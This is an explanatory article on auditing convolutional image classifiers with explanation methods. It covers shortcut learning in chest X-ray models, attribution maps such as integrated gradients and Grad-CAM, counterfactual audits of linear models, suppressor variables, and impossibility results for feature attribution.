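# Using model explanations to audit convolutional neural networks for image classification

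## What an audit of an image classifier looks for

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in an image and returns a score for each of several categories, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Its developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing the rule it applies. An audit systematically checks what such a classifier relies on, to decide whether it is fit for use. The auditor may work inside or outside the organisation that built it. Accuracy figures alone are not enough for an audit, because a network can be accurate for the wrong reason. Much of the work therefore uses explanations, which are methods for finding out which parts of an image, or which patterns in it, a prediction depended on.

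In the best-known case, described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used images from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but that whole range is below 0.931.

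The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images carried the label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gets an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. That rule is useless within a single hospital, where the same network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

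Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance on purpose. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, it scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

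The study's famous heatmaps, which highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, came from a second network trained only to identify the hospital. That network was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Later accounts tend to confuse the two networks. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the pneumonia model itself as relying on hospital-specific markers. The evidence about the pneumonia network is strong but indirect, since it rests on the pattern of scores. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

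### From pixels to a score

A greyscale X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The sum is 0 over an evenly lit patch, because the products cancel. It is 3 over a vertical edge where the image goes from dark (0) to light (1) from left to right, and −3 where it goes from light to dark. The grid of these sums is called a feature map, and it shows where the filter's pattern occurs.

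The network then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, this removes the light-to-dark edges from the map. Pooling then shrinks the map by replacing each small block with its largest or average value. Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's feature maps, so their filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns and to larger areas of the image. Training sets all the weights. DenseNet-121, the architecture that Zech and colleagues used, has about seven million weights.

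By the end of that network each feature map is only 7 by 7, and each of its 49 cells stands for a broad region of the X-ray. The usual last step is to average each map into a single number and pass these averages to a linear layer, which computes

logit = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here a₁ is the average of the first feature map, w₁ is the weight that the class gives to that map, and b is a constant. The logit is the raw score for a class, before a further function turns it into a probability. Because this last step only averages and adds, one can also score each of the 49 regions and then average the scores. Zech and colleagues drew their heatmaps from such regional scores. The arithmetic is the same for lung tissue and a metal token, so if a filter that responds to the token helps to lower the training error, its weight grows.

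Since about 2021, convolutional networks have faced serious competition from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other. Convolutional networks remain competitive, particularly in medicine. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a review, rates small convolutional networks as the most mature choice for point-of-care devices that must produce results quickly. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that convolutional networks also tend to perform better when data are scarce and the important detail is local, as in recognising leukaemia cells, while transformers do better when data are plentiful and context matters. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*,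 trained one of each on the same NIH chest X-rays and got similar average AUCs of 0.847 for the convolutional network and 0.837 for the transformer.

### Shortcuts, and why a held-out test misses them

The hospital of origin is a shortcut for pneumonia, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, more precisely defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. Such a correlation becomes harmful when a model bases its decisions on it.

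Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background predicts "waterbird" even in a carefully gathered set of photographs. Others come from how the photographs were sampled, for example if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. According to the survey, relevance also depends on the purpose. If the task were to classify habitats, the classifier should rely on the water rather than the bird. An auditor therefore needs a statement of what the classifier is supposed to use before counting any finding against it.

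Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse knew when to stop tapping by reacting to involuntary cues in the questioner's body language.

Developers normally split their image collection at random, train the classifier on one part and test it on the rest. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same shortcut into both parts.

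Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but was reduced to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location. Rules based on the object's shape, its location or the number of white pixels all fit the original images. When competing rules give the same answer on every image from a source, more images from that source can't distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have learned this particular shortcut, since its design prevents it from using location in that way, but it can still learn many others.

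Switching to a transformer doesn't prevent a classifier from learning shortcuts, because the shortcuts are in the data. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared five architectures, one of them a transformer, on COVID-19 X-ray data and found them about equally good at picking up telltale differences in contrast and sharpness.

Testing a classifier on images from another source exposes many of its weaknesses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. A DenseNet-161 trained on a Spanish collection had an AUC of 0.944 on images from that collection but 0.646 on images from Stanford. They also trained a network to identify which collection an image came from, as the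 2018 detector had done for hospitals, and it did so almost perfectly.

A test on outside data measures a classifier's performance but does not explain it. The score of Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network fell from 0.857 on NIH data to 0.824 on Stanford data, and rose from 0.829 on NIH data to 0.893 on Hanoi data. The two NIH scores differ because Stanford and Hanoi share different sets of findings with NIH. The rise is consistent with the cleaner labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on each diagnosis, but it does not show whether the network uses shortcuts.

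Some shortcuts also work across hospitals. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, so drains appear on the X-rays of already diagnosed patients in any hospital. A network that detects drains could pass many tests and still miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. Zech and colleagues warned of this in 2018, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still gives the drain as the typical shortcut for pneumothorax.

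### Three questions for an audit

The narrowest question an auditor can ask is whether the model uses a particular feature. The auditor must already suspect a feature, such as the drain or the token, and can then test it fairly cleanly by changing only that feature in the image and checking whether the prediction changes.

An auditor can ask which features a model uses without already suspecting a particular one. Explanations are most useful for this question, but the auditor can never be sure the answer is complete, because a search that finds two shortcuts may have missed a third.

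The decision whether to use a model should depend on how much a feature contributes to its errors. A network may rely slightly on a marker and rarely make mistakes because of it. One way to measure the effect is to sort the test images by the feature and compare error rates. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for pneumothorax, dividing X-rays into four groups by whether the patient had the condition and whether a drain was visible. The group to watch is patients with the condition and no visible drain.

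In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. The positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps to see what the networks used. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image edges and the laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 towards the class the marker came from, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other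 hospitals. Even the remaining half may not have come from signs of disease, because networks could detect features such as the patient's sex equally well at the new hospitals, and these can also correlate with the diagnosis.

Finding that a network's internal features contain some piece of information does not answer any of these questions, though it is easily mistaken for an answer. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained pneumonia models in a way that made the hospital harder to identify from their features. Performance at a new hospital improved in some cases, but not reliably, so the presence of hospital information had been a poor guide to how much it harmed performance.

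### The explanations, and who can compute them

Auditors can use four main kinds of explanation. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel or region of one image by how much it contributed to one output. A concept is a pattern that people can name, such as stripes. The auditor represents it as a direction in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly the output responds to it. A counterfactual image is the original image changed as little as possible to get a different prediction. Influential training images are those whose removal before training would have changed a given prediction the most.

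What an auditor can compute depends on their access to the model. A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet may see only its outputs. It can still make a rough attribution map by covering parts of an image and recording how the score changes. It can also edit a suspect feature or search for a counterfactual image by trial and error. These methods take many queries, and if the system returns only a label, they miss effects too small to change it.

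An auditor who has the model's weights can compute attribution maps that trace a score back through the layers, use concept-based explanations, and search for counterfactual images much more efficiently. A regulator or contracted auditor might get the weights if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

An auditor who has the training data, and not just the weights, can check which shortcuts the model could have learned without running it, for instance by comparing pneumonia rates between hospitals. Tracing influential training images generally requires both the data and the weights. The developer's own staff have both, but they also have the strongest interest in an audit that finds no problems.

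Outsiders who lack access to a system sometimes build their own copy. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks like the published COVID-19 systems, on similar public data, which gave them full access to the networks they studied. Their results concern a training method that several systems shared, so an auditor of any one of those systems would still have to check whether the results hold for it.

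## Why a convolutional network is harder to audit than a linear model

An auditor who has a model's weights still has to work out what the model relies on, and how hard that is depends on the kind of model. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of its input by a fixed weight and adds up the products and a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

As a classifier, it predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

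Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, neighbourhood and debt, each expressed as a number. The weights are 2, 0 and −1, and the constant is −1. An applicant with the values 3, 5 and 1 scores 6 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the lender approves the loan. The contributions of 6, 0 and −1 are exact because they are the terms the model adds up. The weights are the same for every applicant, so another unit of debt always lowers the score by 1, whatever the applicant's income, and the neighbourhood never affects it. An auditor who has read the three weights and the constant therefore knows how the model scores every possible applicant.

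The contributions depend on the starting point. Measured from a baseline input x′ instead of from zero, the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). These contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers all attribution methods that are complete, give zero to any feature that never affects the output, and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. It shows that on a linear model, all such methods return exactly the contributions above. On a curved function the methods can give different scores, and the paper's bound on the difference grows with the curvature and the number of features.

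### Auditing a linear model through queries

An auditor can learn a lot about a linear model without seeing its weights. The shortest way to change the model's decision is to move the input straight along w, because any sideways movement adds distance without changing the score. The nearest point on the boundary between the two classes is therefore

x′ = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The score at x′ is exactly 0, and a tiny step further changes the label. For the loan applicant, ‖w‖² is 5, so the formula subtracts 4/5 of each weight from the matching feature and gives x′ = (1.4, 5, 1.8). The difference between the applicant and this counterfactual is (1.6, 0, −0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights 2, 0 and −1. A single counterfactual thus reveals every weight up to a common scale, and it shows that the neighbourhood has no effect.

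*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) turns this into an audit procedure with guarantees. In the paper's set-up, a company keeps its model secret but answers an outside auditor's queries. For each input, the company returns the predicted label and an explanation of a kind that both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one suspect feature, such as pen marks on an X-ray. The model counts as sensitive if any two inputs that differ only in that feature get different labels.

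An auditor without explanations can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspect feature until one pair gets different labels. If 1% of all pairs get different labels, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. This method works for any model, but it takes more pairs when the effect is rarer. Yadav and colleagues proved that one query is enough for any linear classifier if the company returns the nearest counterfactual with each label. The auditor only has to check whether the suspect feature differs between the input and its counterfactual.

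Other explanations, such as anchors, are less efficient. An anchor is a box around the input, defined by a range for each feature, inside which all or nearly all inputs get the same label. In the worst case, a truthful anchor adds no information beyond the label. For example, if the constant b is 0, multiplying all features by the same positive number never changes the label, so an anchor that covers only such multiples is useless. The auditor then needs a number of queries proportional to the number of features, as with labels alone.

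Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors did better in experiments on income, forest cover and credit default data. They took up to 30 extra labelled points from each anchor and measured how quickly the auditor could estimate the weights. On the income data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries with anchors as without them.

These audits need few queries because the auditor knows the model's form in advance. Yadav and colleagues used the structure of decision trees in a similar way. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold comparisons, and each explanation was the path the input took through the tree. With these explanations, auditing an income-classification tree with 1,158 nodes took 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing.

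The audits also assume that the company is honest. An auditor can't detect a company that answers every query from a model other than its real one, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can easily check that a counterfactual gets a different label. Checking that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder, and for some kinds of model computationally intractable.

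### Large weights on uninformative features

The weights of a linear model describe exactly how it computes its output, but auditors can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues gave a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). A researcher records brain activity through two channels. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a strong disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

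x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best linear model subtracts the second channel from the first, since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second channel matters as much as the first, although it contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Contributions have the same problem as weights. If s is 1 and d is 5, the channels are 6 and 5, and their contributions are 6 and −5. An auditor might take the second channel for strong evidence against the prediction, when the model only uses it to remove d from the first. The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel correlated with the label at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlated with the label at 0.92.

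*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease that changes the level of a marker in the body, where the marker's normal level also differs between men and women. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses than one that uses the marker alone. The better model therefore gives sex a weight, even if men and women get the disease equally often.

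Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how strongly the two vary together. In the two-channel example, the output is s. If signal and disturbance are independent, the covariance is the variance of s for the first channel and 0 for the second, which is the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirmed this result mathematically. It also found that two other common measures of importance, which alter or shuffle a feature and record the effect, still give the suppressor a non-zero score.

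The covariance, however, does not show whether the model uses a feature. A third channel that also carried the signal would have a high covariance with the output even if its weight were zero. The weight does show whether the model uses a feature, because changing x₂ changes the output. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the weight that x₂ is a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label in the available data and a suppressor like x₂ does not.

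The same ambiguity affects explanations of more complex models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists methods that assign importance to suppressors, including integrated gradients, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, and concludes that such methods can't by themselves identify confounding. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) again uses the two-channel example to explain why attributions for non-linear models need correcting. An X-ray classifier might use the brightness of an empty corner to correct for exposure. Its attribution map could highlight the corner and look just like the map from a classifier that uses the corner to recognise the hospital. An auditor with the data can begin to separate these cases by checking whether the corner alone predicts the diagnosis.

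### Whether people catch a transparent model's mistakes

People may miss a model's errors even when they can read the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and only some participants could see its weights as well as its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

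In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

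The effect depended on the procedure. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. It returned in the fourth, but largely disappeared for participants who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the additional numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested only laypeople, with one kind of model and one task.

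An auditor's position is more like the researchers' than the participants'. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights, noticed the large weight on bathrooms, and constructed an extreme apartment that would fool the model. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. Transparency helped them because they were looking for failures and could choose the inputs, whereas the participants had to judge whatever apartment came next.

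### What changes in a convolutional network

An auditor can't search a convolutional network for extreme cases in this way, partly because its inputs have no fixed meaning. An input that records bathrooms means the same thing for every apartment, but the pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show lung in one X-ray, rib in the next, and a metal token in a third. Even a linear model of the pixels would have this problem, and its weights would be exact but hard to interpret. In a convolutional network, the filter weights aren't even tied to particular positions, because the network applies each filter across the whole image.

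The effect of a pixel also changes from image to image. For any one image, each ReLU in the network either passes its input on or outputs 0. While these switches stay as they are, and any pooling step that picks the largest value picks it from the same place, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. Close to that image, the network is therefore equivalent to a linear model:

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

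The weights w(x) are exact, but they hold only until a switch flips. Take a tiny network that measures the contrast between two pixels:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the pixels are 3 and 1, the left-hand ReLU is on and the other is off, so the score is 2 and the weights are 1 and −1. If the pixels are 1 and 3, the score is still 2, but the weights are −1 and 1, so brightening the first pixel now lowers the score instead of raising it. An auditor who averaged the weights over both images would get 0 for each pixel and might conclude that the network uses neither. A real network has a vast number of combinations of on and off ReLUs, and an auditor who examines a thousand images sees at most a thousand of them.

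Features also interact. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a metal token in the corner of an X-ray and x₂ be 1 if there is a letter on it, and let each be 0 otherwise. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing the token, the letter or both lowers the score by 1. In a linear model the separate effects would add up to the joint effect, but here they add up to twice as much. A complete attribution might give each feature 0.5, which has the right total but wrongly suggests that half of the score would remain without the letter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

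The nearest counterfactual is usually of little help with images, though it is very useful for a linear model. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features. Suppose that a linear model gives each one a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the image has a score of 2. The nearest counterfactual, by the formula above, changes each pixel by only about 0.004 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. The two images look identical to a person, but the tiny changes add up to enough to change the classification. The same thing happens in convolutional networks, where researchers call such a change adversarial noise. Yadav and colleagues note that finding the nearest counterfactual is the same problem as finding the closest adversarial input.

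An auditor can recover a linear model's weights by subtracting the original image from its counterfactual. For a convolutional network, that difference is noise that mostly reflects the local weights, which may be quite different for another image. To get a counterfactual image that a person can learn from, the auditor has to add constraints that keep it realistic.

### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

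Attribution methods are meant to give auditors of complex networks something like the exact contributions available from a linear model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model behaves. The proof assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to include functions made of many straight pieces, which can change direction between the baseline input and the image. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

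A case with a single feature shows why completeness causes trouble. Let x be the intensity of a watermark, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline input, and compare three models:

A: f(x) = x
B: f(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)
C: f(x) = 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

All three models output 0 for the baseline and 1 for the image. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 in each model. But if the watermark becomes slightly fainter, model A's score falls, model B's rises, and model C's stays the same. The attribution depends only on the scores at the baseline and the image, so it does not show how the score changes near the image, which the auditor wants to know.

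Bilodeau and colleagues express the general result in terms of errors. Suppose that an auditor sees only the attributions and has to decide whether a model reacts to the watermark. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging a model that does react, and specificity is the probability of correctly clearing one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

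specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who is guaranteed to flag at least 90% of the models that react, whichever models those are, therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the models that do not. Flagging 90% of models at random, without looking at the attributions, would work equally well.

This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee based on attributions alone, but the attributions for a particular trained network may still be informative. The result doesn't apply to linear models, because their output changes at a constant rate between the baseline input and the image. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly describes how a model responds to very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on three standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles). Complete and linear methods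 often performed close to random guessing, so the problem is not confined to specially constructed functions.

*Sum-of-Parts* plays down the theorem, arguing that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail to capture a highly non-linear model. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but auditors often use attribution maps as if they were such a summary. Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by dropping some of the requirements. They consider completeness too restrictive and build attributions from simple functions, keeping only linearity. The theorem does not cover the resulting methods, but this alone doesn't make them reliable.

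Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and testing it directly. An auditor who wants to know whether changing certain pixels affects the score can make many random changes to those pixels and run the model on each altered image. The theorem does not apply to this test, because the auditor observes the model's behaviour near the image instead of inferring it from a single set of attribution scores. A test involving 10 pixels takes about 20,000 queries, which is easy for an auditor who has the weights but could be expensive for a hospital that pays for each prediction. Testing whether the model relies on one whole object, such as a metal token, takes far fewer queries, since the auditor can add or remove the object as a unit.

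### Making the last layer readable

The last layer of a convolutional network is linear, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each averaged feature map, or deep feature, contributes to a class's logit. The network is hard to audit because there are so many of these contributions. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 deep features, so its last layer needs more than two million weights to cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

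Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one in which most weights are exactly 0. They left the rest of the trained network unchanged and fitted new weights β by minimising

prediction error + λ[α Σ|βᵢ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σβᵢ²]

The sum of absolute values pushes weights that contribute little all the way to 0. The sum of squares makes the solution more stable when features are correlated. A larger λ leaves fewer features. Wong and colleagues fitted the layer for a range of λ values and chose the sparsest version whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

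About 20 to 30 deep features per class were enough for ImageNet, where accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell more on a task with 10 kinds of scene, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

Reading only the largest weights of the original layer does not give an auditor the same benefit, because the features with those weights are a poor summary of what the network uses. Wong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by keeping only the ten features with the largest weights for each class. Accuracy with the original layer dropped to 58.46%, similar to the 55.22% it reached when they discarded those ten features and kept the rest. With the sparse layer, the top ten features alone gave 69.78%, and all the others together gave only 10.84%.

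The sparse layer also made the network easier for people to predict. Online workers saw pictures representing five of the features the network used for a class, along with their weights, but not the class's name. They then had to predict which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the original one, compared with 33.33% for random guessing.

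Other researchers looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. Some of the patterns belonged to the surroundings rather than the object, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Adding these patterns to other photographs consistently made the network with the sparse layer predict "ballplayer" or "snorkel", but it fooled the original network only in some cases. An auditor who finds a shortcut in the sparse version therefore still has to test for it in the network actually in use.

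Later researchers have used the last layer to repair networks. Deep feature reweighting, a method from 2023, refits that layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This requires knowing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods in 2026 and found that this requirement often made such methods impractical. The most consistent method in their comparison instead added counterfactual images to the training data.

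A sparse last layer is still a linear model, so a feature with a large weight may be a suppressor. A bigger problem is that each deep feature is the output of all the convolutional layers before it, with their changing weights and interactions. An auditor can see from the last layer that a class depends on 25 features, but not what those features detect.

Wong and colleagues tried to interpret each feature by generating an artificial image that activates it strongly, and by marking the regions responsible in the photographs that activate it most. The artificial images generated from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, possibly because these networks rely partly on patterns that people can't see. Wong and colleagues therefore drew most of their published examples from a network trained to resist adversarial noise, whose features are easier to recognise. With its original last layer,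 this network had an accuracy of 61.23% on ImageNet, almost 13 percentage points below that of the ordinary network.

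## Computing an attribution map

To compute an attribution map, an auditor has to choose which output to explain, which method to use, which baseline input to compare the image with, and how to display the scores. Software often makes some of these choices by default, and any of these choices can hide a shortcut the network uses or make it seem to use one it doesn't.

A toy classifier makes the differences easy to calculate. It has two inputs: t is the evidence from a tag in the corner of a photograph, and s is the evidence from the object's shape. Its score is the larger of the two:

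f(t, s) = max(t, s)

Real networks contain this function wherever a pooling step keeps only the largest value. In the image under audit, t = 1 and s = 0.8, so the score is 1. The baseline input, (0, 0), has neither tag nor object and scores 0. The tag is a shortcut, but the classifier would still give a score of 0.8 without it, so it is not obvious how to divide the credit.

### Choosing the output

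Each class has its own logit and therefore its own map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed cat and dog maps for a photograph containing both animals, and each map highlighted only the animal it was computed for. Comparing the maps for the predicted and correct classes therefore helps when an image is misclassified.

A shortcut can also work by lowering the score of a rival class. Suppose a hospital's token lowers the logit for "healthy" and leaves the logit for "pneumonia" unchanged. The token makes a pneumonia diagnosis more likely, but the map for the pneumonia logit gives it a score of zero. A map of the difference between the two logits includes the token's effect on each.

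Probabilities cause a different problem. A network usually turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The softmax function is almost flat when the network is confident. If the logits of two classes are 10 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.99995. Covering a patch that contributes 2 to the first logit lowers the probability only to 0.99966, so the patch barely shows up in a map of probabilities. A feature that adds the same amount to every logit has a high score in each logit's map but no effect on any probability. An auditor who receives only probabilities can recover the difference between two logits as log p₁ − log p₂, unless the system rounds too coarsely.

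### Methods that need the weights

The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel. In the toy classifier, a small increase in t raises the score by the same amount and a small increase in s has no effect, so the gradient is 1 for the tag and 0 for the shape.

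The gradient fails as an attribution when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the entire score comes from x. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, because neighbouring pixels can have very different local weights.

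SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the gradients:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. At 10%, the shape overtakes the tag in about 8% of the toy classifier's noisy copies, so the tag scores 0.92 and the shape scores 0.08. At 20%, the scores are 0.76 and 0.24. The shape's score therefore depends on the noise level the auditor chooses. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making them brighter than white, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that this leaves noise in the finished map.

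*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 78.9% of images with SmoothGrad and 55.6% with the plain gradient. This is only weak support for using SmoothGrad in an audit, because if a network relies on a tag, the highest-scoring pixel should be on the tag, not the object.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem of flat regions by following the output all the way from the baseline input x′ to the image x:

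φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

To approximate the integral, the auditor blends the baseline into the image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires, and using more steps if they do not.

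The blended inputs of the toy classifier are (α, 0.8α), with α going from 0 to 1. The tag has the larger value in all of them, so the gradient is always 1 for the tag and 0 for the shape. The scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for the tag and 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the shape. They would be the same if the shape's value, s, were 0.99, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the object.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, scores regions instead of pixels. It uses the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. The auditor computes the gradient of the logit with respect to each cell of each feature map, and averages it over the cells of the map to get one weight αₖ per map. The regional scores are

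ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

and software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. In a network that ends by averaging its feature maps and applying a linear layer, αₖ is proportional to the weight wₖ in that layer. Apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM then gives essentially the regional scores from which Zech and colleagues drew their heatmaps. If the toy classifier's tag and shape each have their own feature map, Grad-CAM highlights only the tag.

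Grad-CAM takes little compute, but its maps are coarse. With a 7-by-7 grid, each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, so a small token blends into its surroundings. The ReLU removes all regions that count against the class, including any shortcut that works by lowering the class score. An auditor can reveal these regions by repeating the calculation with the logit negated.

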